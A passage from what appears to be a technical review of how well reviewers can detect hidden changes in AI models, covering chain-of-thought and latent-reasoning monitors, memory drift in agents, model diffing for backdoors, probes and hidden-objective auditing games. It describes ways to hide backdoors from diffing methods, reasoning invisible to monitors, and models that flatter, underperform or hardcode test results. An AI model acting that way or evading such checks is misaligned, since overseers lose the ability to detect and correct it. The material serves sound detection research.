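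A monitor that watches a fixed part of the state has a further problem, because the components that carry the output can change with the text. *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models* (Bhattacharya, 2026) measured this change in Mamba models. In the most affected layers, a fixed half of the components, chosen on other texts, reproduced the output with about twice the error of a half chosen for the text being tested. Choosing the components on the first half of a passage captured only about a fifth to a quarter of the possible improvement on the second half. The components whose role changed most were the slow ones, which store information longest and are where a lasting hidden difference would matter most.

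Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, test a score for how strongly each token influences all later outputs. They compute it backwards through the text, much like an observability Gramian. Recent tokens scored highest. The score could help a reviewer find the sentence that led to an odd answer, but computing it requires access to the model's internals.

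### Reasoning in continuous vectors

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so reviewers can read it. *Latent reasoning* models instead feed an internal vector back into the network for several steps and write only the answer. This kind of feedback carries the risk described in Theorem 3.

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested how much a reviewer loses. They added a hint to each question, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably 1020. Several kinds of monitor then had to detect whether the hint had changed the model's answer, without seeing what the model answered when there was no hint. The measure is again the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

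On school mathematics, a monitor that read written reasoning scored about 0.92. For CODI, a latent reasoning model, a monitor that saw only the answer scored 0.81. Translating CODI's reasoning vectors into their nearest words raised the score to 0.89, and a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, scored 0.90. The written reasoning revealed the hint's influence because the answer contradicted the last calculation in 79% of the cases where the hint drove the answer, compared with 4% of the others.

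On everyday questions, written reasoning helped much less, since a model can write plausible support for almost any answer. The probes also did worse on a new set of such questions. For SIM-CoT, another latent reasoning model, the probe's score fell from 0.78 to 0.53, which is close to guessing. These results come from models with only 1 billion weights that were fine-tuned to follow hints, so they don't show how well monitors would work on a large model with a habit it acquired on its own.

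Other studies disagree about how much researchers can learn from the vectors. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that the vectors contain reasoning steps that researchers can decode and steer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) finds that the vectors' influence on the answer varies widely, so a readable pattern may not have produced the answer. A reviewer should therefore change the vector and check whether the answer changes.

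Ordinary models partly share this problem. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that frontier models can already reason while writing meaningless tokens that are the same for every question. Such a model is observable in Liu and colleagues' sense, because the text and the weights determine every activation, but a person reading the text learns nothing about the reasoning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes whether frontier models will switch to latent reasoning as an open question. Vectors carry far more information than words, but models learn to reason in natural language during pretraining, and moving them away from it would probably take a lot of further training.

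### Agents with stored memory

An agent that keeps notes about its users carries part of its state from one conversation to the next. The notes are usually plain text, so a reviewer with access to them can read this part of the state completely, but predicting what the agent will do with it is harder.

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents harmless notes about a user's private life and then an unrelated professional task. One note said that the user skims novels, and the agent then had to choose how thoroughly to validate a product catalogue before merging it. Across 105 scenarios and eight models, such notes moved between 38% and 83% of the critical settings to a worse value, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral notes.

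The team had refined the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible, so these rates don't show how often drift happens in normal use. When they reassigned the notes to other scenarios to remove shared vocabulary, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% in GPT-5.4.

Reading the settings would have caught this drift, and looking inside the model might have, but reading the notes would not, because none of them mentions the task. In a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, the notes shifted the activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be hasty or careless. Shifting the activations back restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant notes reduced the rate of worse settings only from 50% to 33%. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) also reports that personal memories can silently change logging, approval steps and other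 safeguards.

A model can behave incorrectly even when its notes are correct. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 306 questions for which the system supplied the right evidence. The model still failed 36 of them, and an audit of the memory store would not have detected these failures. AI judges attributed 16 of them to the model's use of an outdated value.

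An agent's notes can also drift, for example when it repeatedly summarises its own summaries. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes to measure this by converting the memory and a trusted record into vectors and computing the distance between them. This should catch a gradual change of subject or tone, but it could easily miss a refund limit that changes from €50 to €500, because the rest of the sentence stays the same.

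*DriftGuard* (2026) measures the effect on behaviour instead. It compares paired runs of an agent that differ in one memory, and records whether the agent chooses a different tool, different settings or a different order of steps. It then checks whether the change led to a security violation or a failed task. The comparison would catch the kind of drift that Dabas and colleagues found, even though the notes look harmless, but only on a task where the memory affects what the agent does.

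## Measuring a few chosen properties from outputs, activations and weights

DriftGuard records what an agent does and makes no attempt to reconstruct everything in its memory. Engineers take the same shortcut with systems that are too large to observe completely. The operator of a power grid may need to estimate conditions at only a few stations, and the shop may need to know only how readily its model gives refunds. Neither has to recover the whole state. (The state is the model's weights again, except in the experiments on activations.)

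### Functional observability

Montanari, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks*, consider a system whose owner wants to know only $z = Fx$, where each row of the matrix $F$ is one weighted sum of the state variables. The system is *functionally observable* if its inputs and measurements determine $z$, even if the rest of the state stays hidden. The test compares two ranks:

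$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{bmatrix}\mathcal{O}\\ F\end{bmatrix} = \operatorname{rank}(\mathcal{O}).$$

Adding the rows of $F$ to the observability matrix $\mathcal{O}$ must not raise its rank. This means that every row of $F$ must be a linear combination of the rows of $\mathcal{O}$, which is Kalman's condition for a single weighted sum. If $F$ is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary rank test.

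The example network has ten state variables and sensors on two of them. The observability matrix has rank 9 because one variable influences neither sensor, even indirectly. The system is therefore unobservable, but the owner wants to know a different variable, which does influence a sensor, and the test for that variable succeeds. A functional observer, which estimates only that variable, has to track two numbers. In a slightly altered network that is fully observable, an ordinary observer has to track eight numbers, while the functional observer still tracks two. Removing one of the two sensors leaves the target recoverable, but the functional observer then has to track seven numbers, so extra sensors can greatly reduce computation.

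*Nonlinear Functional Estimation* (Muntwiler, Köhler and Zeilinger, 2023) studies functional detectability, a weaker form of the definition that applies when an engineer can build a stable estimator for some function of the state but not for the whole state. *Functional observability and subspace reconstruction in nonlinear systems* (2023) extends the definition to nonlinear systems and nonlinear functions of the state, which is the relevant case for a neural network.

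### Which dispositions the sampled answers determine

Let $g(w)$ be a disposition expressed as a number, such as the average log-probability that the model grants a refund over a set of Portuguese complaints. A small weight change $d$ changes it by about $\nabla g \cdot d$ and changes the sampled answers by about $Jd$. If the gradient $\nabla g$ is a combination of the rows of $J$, with coefficients $a$, then

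$$\nabla g \cdot d = a^{\top}(Jd),$$

and the reviewers can calculate the change in the disposition from answers they already have. If it is not, part of $\nabla g$ is at right angles to every row. Moving the weights along that part changes the disposition and, to first order, none of the sampled answers.

In the two-unit network with $b$ fixed at 3, the gradient of $f(5)$ with respect to $w_1$ and $w_2$ is $(5, 2)$. Samples at 1 and 2 give the rows $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$, and no combination of these has a second entry other than zero. A sample at 4 adds the row $(4, 1)$. Since

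$$(5, 2) = 2\,(4, 1) - 3\,(1, 0),$$

the reviewer can now work out that $f(5) = 2f(4) - 3f(1)$ without ever testing the input 5. After the change of $w_2$ to $-4$, the answers at 4 and 1 are 0 and 1, so $f(5)$ must be $-3$, which is correct.

This no longer works if the update can also change $b$. With $w_2 = -4$, changing $b$ from 3 to 3.5 raises $f(4)$ to 2 and leaves $f(1)$ at 1. The formula then predicts 1 for $f(5)$, but the true value is $-1$. Sampling at 6 as well solves the problem, because $f(5)$ is halfway between $f(4)$ and $f(6)$ as long as the line bends below 4. Reviewers therefore need to know which weights an update could have changed before they can say what their sample covers.

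The test also shares a limitation with every rank test, which is that it doesn't measure how much errors in the readings affect the estimate. If the reviewer samples 3.1 instead of 4, the gradient still lies in the span, but the formula becomes $f(5) = 20f(3.1) - 57f(1)$. An error of 0.01 in the reading at 3.1 then causes an error of 0.2 in the estimate, ten times as much as the same error at 4.

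Researchers in machine learning have a graded version, which they use to find predictions that the training data leave open. *Detecting Underspecification with Local Ensembles* (2019) proposes a score for how much of a prediction's gradient lies in directions along which the training loss is nearly flat. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021) gives a version for the loss on a test point,

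$$\mathcal{E}(z) = \lVert U^{\top}\nabla \mathcal{L}(z)\rVert,$$

where the columns of $U$ are the flat directions. If we use the gradient of the prediction instead, and the samples at 1 and 2 as the training data, the only flat direction in the two-unit network is $w_2$. The score is then 0 for the input 2.5, 2 for the input 5 and 7 for the input 10. On several small datasets, the score was related to how much predictions varied among models that fitted the training data about equally well, though the relation was weaker on a noisy diabetes dataset. The user has to decide how flat a direction must be to count, and a poor choice leaves out directions that matter.

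Reviewers who have the old weights could run such a test before an update to see which dispositions their prompts would cover. The calculation uses only the inner products between gradients, so for 5,000 prompts they would store a 5,000 by 5,000 table instead of a matrix with 8 billion columns. CrispEdit worked with as few as 100 reference samples, which suggests that a modest sample may cover much of a broad ability, though not necessarily a narrow habit.

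### Someone has to choose what to measure

In the engineering theory, the owner of the system supplies $F$. A grid operator, for example, can point to a station and ask for the conditions there. To compute the gradient of the shop model's willingness to refund in Portuguese, the reviewers need Portuguese complaints, and once they have those, they can send them to the updated model instead. The span test could still help them choose 50 complaints that stand in for 5,000, but it can't reveal a disposition that nobody thought of.

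The difficulty is worse for broad properties such as honesty, because nobody has a formula for them. Reviewers could use a proxy, such as the average probability of a true answer across 10,000 factual questions, which has a gradient. But a model could score perfectly on it and still deceive users about its own mistakes. Choosing a proxy is much like choosing which inputs to sample.

### Access to every weight

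According to one argument, observability is hardly a problem for AI because the developer holds every weight, can record every activation and controls the computer on which the model runs. Nobody has comparable access to a chemical reactor or a brain. In the notation used here, the output matrix $C$ is the identity, so every gradient lies in the span. The argument's proviso is that using this access will probably require large advances in interpretability, the study of what a network's internal quantities do.

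The argument is correct about Kalman's question. An edit made by AlphaEdit can leave every sampled answer almost unchanged, but anyone who subtracts the old weights from the new ones will find it. In the two-unit network, a reader can also work out from the weights how the model's behaviour has changed, since computing $f(5)$ from $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = -4$ and $b = 3$ takes a few seconds.

Someone with a large model's weights can compute its answer to any prompt, but still has to choose the prompts. The weights determine every disposition, but having them doesn't provide a way to find the disposition that matters, or to tell from a change in a million weights whether the model has become more generous, more polite or neither. Even the size of the change can mislead, because swapping two hidden units alters many weights without altering any answer.

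### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Reviewers of an update have an advantage over people inspecting a single unfamiliar model, because they can compare the updated model with its previous version. Researchers call this *model diffing*, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines as the search for differences in the features or circuits of two models. The comparison can use weights, activations or output probabilities.

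A weight difference can reveal both a condition and its effect. Suppose fine-tuning adds to one matrix the change

$$\Delta W = \sigma\, u v^{\top},$$

where $u$ and $v$ are vectors of length 1 and $\sigma$ is the size of the change. When the matrix receives an internal vector $m$, it now adds $\sigma (v \cdot m)\,u$ to what it passes on. If $v \cdot m$ is zero for every English complaint, the change is exactly invisible in English. If $v \cdot m$ is large for Portuguese complaints and $u$ pushes the model towards a refund, the shop has its problem. Both vectors are there in the weights, and a standard matrix decomposition recovers them without a single Portuguese prompt. The reviewer then has to find out what they mean.

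In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested how well this works. They trained five versions of a language model with 4 billion weights, each with a hidden behaviour. In three versions, a rare string triggered the behaviour, such as bringing up whales or complying with harmful requests. In the other two, the trigger was a topic, as it is for the shop. One brought up whales when asked about classical music, and the other expressed a negative view of Elon Musk when asked about him. They translated each main direction of the weight change into a ranked list of words by estimating how the direction would affect the model's final output. The best version of the method ranked a word for the hidden behaviour in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

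Activations can reveal the same kind of information, even on text unrelated to the change. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the old and new versions of a model on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts and averaged the difference in activations. They translated this average into words, and added it to the model's activations to see what the model would then write. Training only on sequences of numbers had given one model a preference for cats, and its average difference translated into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

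They tried this on 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. An AI agent given the results and five questions to ask the models identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. But the agents mostly had to identify the subject of the training data, which is a stand-in for a disposition. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "options", which would fit good advice equally well. From the activation results alone, the agent detected bad training data or abnormal behaviour in three of the six models that had such data.

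The traces also depend on how narrow the training was. Ordinary chat training left little or nothing to find. When the team mixed the training data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents on average no longer identified the training's purpose. The mixing also weakened the false facts the training was meant to implant, strongly in one model and much less in the other two. A company's regular updates use varied data, so this method would probably reveal less about them than about the test models.

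*Diff Mining* (2026) compares two models' next-token probabilities and does not use their internals. In the version that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested, the reviewer runs both models on 1,000 ordinary texts and counts which tokens the new model favours most often. For the backdoors in their original form, this count worked as well as any other method, although none of the texts contained a trigger. Evidently, a change that affects only rare inputs can leave traces in the probabilities on common ones, as the experiments with border inputs also suggested.

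An editor can remove those traces. The team trained a second version of each backdoored model with a penalty for departing from the original on prompts without the trigger. This pushed the words for the hidden behaviour far down the lists from both activations and output probabilities, but barely affected the weight comparison. The weight comparison failed when the team reordered the hidden units, or trained only the matrices that read from the model's main internal channel and not those that write to it. Neither trick hid the backdoor from the other two methods. No method worked against every trick, so reviewers who expect deliberate concealment should use at least two.

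The words were again a stand-in, and the researchers had to know the right word in advance to do the scoring. For each backdoored model, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. A method that searched the weight change for the trigger ranked it first or second in some of the backdoored models, but ranked it just as high in the controls. The method had detected that the model had learned to recognize the trigger, whether or not the model did anything bad in response. In the shop example, it might point to Portuguese after an update that only added some harmless Portuguese examples.

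In model diffing generally, it is hard to tell what caused a difference. Many comparisons use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. A new feature may come from the changed model or from the new text used to train the autoencoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes one remedy, which is to train the autoencoder in stages, with the old model on the new data, the new model on the old data, and finally the new model on the new data. Only features unique to the last stage are likely to come from the fine-tuning.

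The autoencoder can also introduce differences that aren't in the models themselves. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test on artificial models whose shared and separate features were known. One difference between the two groups appeared when the dictionary had 1,024 entries for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 entries for 450.

Other methods start from a change in behaviour that someone has already seen, so the change is not hidden. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) takes a prompt that two versions of a model answer differently, computes the difference between the activations for the two answers, and uses that difference to look for the training examples responsible.

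### Watching the silent directions

Pandey's proposal to monitor the null space of a model's activations avoids the question of which disposition to look for. Let each row of the matrix $H$ hold the activations for one token of a monitored text, and let the $k$ columns of $V_0$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 in which the old model has no activity, so that $HV_0 = 0$. If an update changes the activations by $\Delta H$, the new activity in these directions is

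$$E = \lVert (H + \Delta H)V_0\rVert^2 = \lVert \Delta H\,V_0\rVert^2 .$$

Any value above zero proves that the activations have changed. Pandey's first theorem is meant to say how much. It compares $E$ with the eigenvalues of $G = \Delta H^{\top}\Delta H$, which measure the size of the change in different directions, and correctly shows that

$$k\,\lambda_{\min}(G) \le E \le k\,\lambda_{\max}(G).$$

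It then concludes that if $E$ is at least $\varepsilon$, the smallest eigenvalue must be at least $\varepsilon/k$. That doesn't follow, because the left-hand inequality only bounds the smallest eigenvalue from above. The right-hand inequality shows that the *largest* eigenvalue is at least $\varepsilon/k$.

A change in a single direction is a counterexample. Suppose the monitored text has one token with activations $(10, 0)$, so the second direction is silent, and an update changes them to $(10, 1)$. Then $E = 1$ and $k = 1$, and the theorem says that the smallest eigenvalue is at least 1. But

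$$G = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{bmatrix},$$

whose smallest eigenvalue is 0. The discussion section of the paper speaks of the smallest *non-zero* eigenvalue instead, which doesn't rescue the claim. With two tokens at $(10, 0)$ that move to $(10.1, 0)$ and $(10, 1)$, $E$ is still 1, but the eigenvalues of $G$ are 0.01 and 1.

The error matters because a large smallest eigenvalue would mean that the update had changed the activations in every direction. The corrected theorem shows only that they changed noticeably in at least one direction. An alarm still indicates a real change, but not how widespread it is.

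A second theorem says that, to second order, changes confined to the silent directions don't affect the output distribution. The theorem assumes that the output is insensitive to those directions, which is already most of its conclusion. The assumption is doubtful for real networks. In Hamadouche and Hussain's digit classifier, the output was sensitive to many directions in which ordinary images produced hardly any activity. A hidden disposition could plausibly lie in such directions, since an unusual input might activate them. Pandey's quantity measures changes in the activations, so even if the theorem were corrected and the method tested, it would be a proxy for a change in dispositions.

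### Signals that training preserves or erases

A probe is a learned version of a row of $F$. Researchers collect activations $h$ from cases where they know the value of some property, then fit a vector $v$ and a constant $c$ so that $v \cdot h + c$ predicts that value. They need labelled examples instead of a formula, which helps with properties that people can recognise but not define. But the probe may instead learn something else that correlates with the property in those examples.

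Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tested whether probes that predict a model's loss (how badly it guesses each next token) only repeat what the output reveals. They might, because a model's confidence in its top guess already predicts the loss fairly well. In GPT-2, the rank correlation between the probe and the loss was 0.514, but it fell to 0.289 after Carmichael controlled for confidence and for the overall size of the activations. Across 14 models, these controls removed 60% of the correlation on average.

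The remaining correlation varied greatly between models. In Pythia, a family of models trained on nearly the same data by the same recipe, it was between 0.21 and 0.38 for six designs but only about 0.10 for all three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads. Carmichael calls this remainder "observability", a much narrower idea than Kalman's. A low value means that the probes couldn't read the signal, even though the weights and activations still determine everything the model does. More flexible probes did little better.

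The signal was present early in training and then disappeared from some models. At the earliest checkpoint Carmichael measured, the correlation was 0.315 in the Pythia model with 1 billion weights and 0.297 in the one with 1.4 billion. Both correlations fell sharply partway through training. The correlation recovered to 0.246 by the end of training in the smaller model but finished at 0.106 in the larger one, even though the larger model had become better than the smaller one at predicting text. Carmichael trained a new probe at each checkpoint, so an outdated probe can't explain the loss.

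The title overstates the role of architecture. Within Pythia, no other model had 24 layers or 16 heads, so nobody can tell which of the two mattered. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same overall shape but scored 0.313 and 0.093. Carmichael acknowledges both points and concludes that the training recipe affects which designs lose the signal.

The probe's practical benefit is also smaller than it first appears. When the probe and the confidence score each flagged 20% of GPT-2's tokens, the probe caught errors that the confidence score missed, and these made up 14.9% of all errors. Random flagging in place of the probe would have given 13.0%. On a set of fluent falsehoods, the probe performed close to chance for all three models tested.

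Unexpectedly poor next-token prediction is only a distant proxy for anything a reviewer of dispositions would want to know. But the result about training should worry anyone who uses probes to monitor successive versions of a model. If a deception probe's score falls after an update, the model may have become more honest, or the training may have made the signal harder to read. Retraining the probe won't always show which happened, so reviewers also need behavioural tests.

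### When an estimate guides a correction

Companies monitor models partly to correct them, and a correction can only be as good as the estimate it relies on. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) tested this with a small transformer that read sequences generated by two independent random processes. Each process had a hidden state, and the model learned to estimate both. The relevant state here is the model's running state. Erramilli could calculate the best possible estimate exactly, which provided a correct answer for comparison. Erramilli then used a controller to edit the model's activations and push its belief about the first process towards a target.

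The controller relied on an observer that estimated the current belief. Erramilli tried ten observers, from exact to poor, and kept everything else the same. The larger an observer's error, the further the belief ended up from the target, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

Another experiment used an observer that mixed the two beliefs, adding half of the second to the first, together with an edit that pushed on both in the same proportion. Someone who watched only the target would have seen a success, because the squared error fell from 25.02 to 4.81, not far from the 3.56 that an exact observer achieved. But movement in the second belief, which the controller was supposed to leave alone, rose from 0.037 to 0.079. Because Erramilli changed both the observer and the edit, the experiment doesn't show how much of this side effect came from the faulty estimate. The beliefs are also only stand-ins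 for dispositions, which are far more complex than a toy model's estimate of a random process.

The same work includes a case where $n$ unknowns needed fewer than the $n$ independent readings that the counting argument requires. Erramilli tested how much each of 32 internal components affected the output. Changing them one at a time takes 32 experiments, but four components accounted for 98.4% of the total squared effect. Twelve experiments that each changed several components at once were enough to find those four and predict the effects of new combinations well. Reviewers could also need far fewer experiments if an update's effects are concentrated in a few components.

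The saving depends on dividing the model into the right components beforehand, because an effect concentrated in a few components under one division can be spread across all of them under another. Any method that adds up separate contributions also misses effects that appear only when two components change together. Neither problem was serious in a test on refusals in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, where a simple additive map explained 98.3% of the variation in new combinations of edits. However, Erramilli had chosen refusal as the disposition to measure in advance.

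### Audits for hidden objectives

Auditing games come closer to the reviewers' situation, because the auditors don't know what they are looking for. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and others try to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier games with human auditors. In one, run by Marks and colleagues in 2025, three of four teams found that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its trainers scored it. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, access to models' answers alone was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

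Human teams can play such a game only once, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They built 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, covering 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them all not to confess. The behaviours were actual dispositions, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any was right.

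| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Reports from a standard set of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Many openings put into the model's mouth | 51.6% |
| Many messages that the model writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The last three tools need no access to the model's internals. A second AI model supplies them with a wide variety of prompts, and most of the benefit came from this variety, since without the second model they did no better than plain chat. This result supports the nonlinear theory's emphasis on varied inputs.

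Tools that used the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had only light training against confessing. Where the training against confessing was more thorough, these tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 points. The honesty tool did harm partly because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then pursued.

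An agent can get a useful clue from inside a network and still miss the behavior behind it. In one case, some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed the agent features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. But the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never gave the models an impossible problem. This failure is partly due to the agent, which is weak by current standards, and a better one might make more use of the same clue.

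The agent also never compared a model with its earlier version, as reviewers of an update could. But all 56 models had the kind of narrow training that leaves traces, so dispositions that arise gradually in ordinary training may be harder to find.

The behaviour most like the shop's was a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this in plain chat, and none of the tools that used the internals helped. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which supplied the input that the auditors lacked. The agent followed this up and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. Reviewers of the shop's model could ask it to write complaints from customers and check whether unusually many are in Portuguese. This check would be unreliable, because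 no tool raised the agent's success rate by more than about 2 points against models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the more thorough training against confessing.
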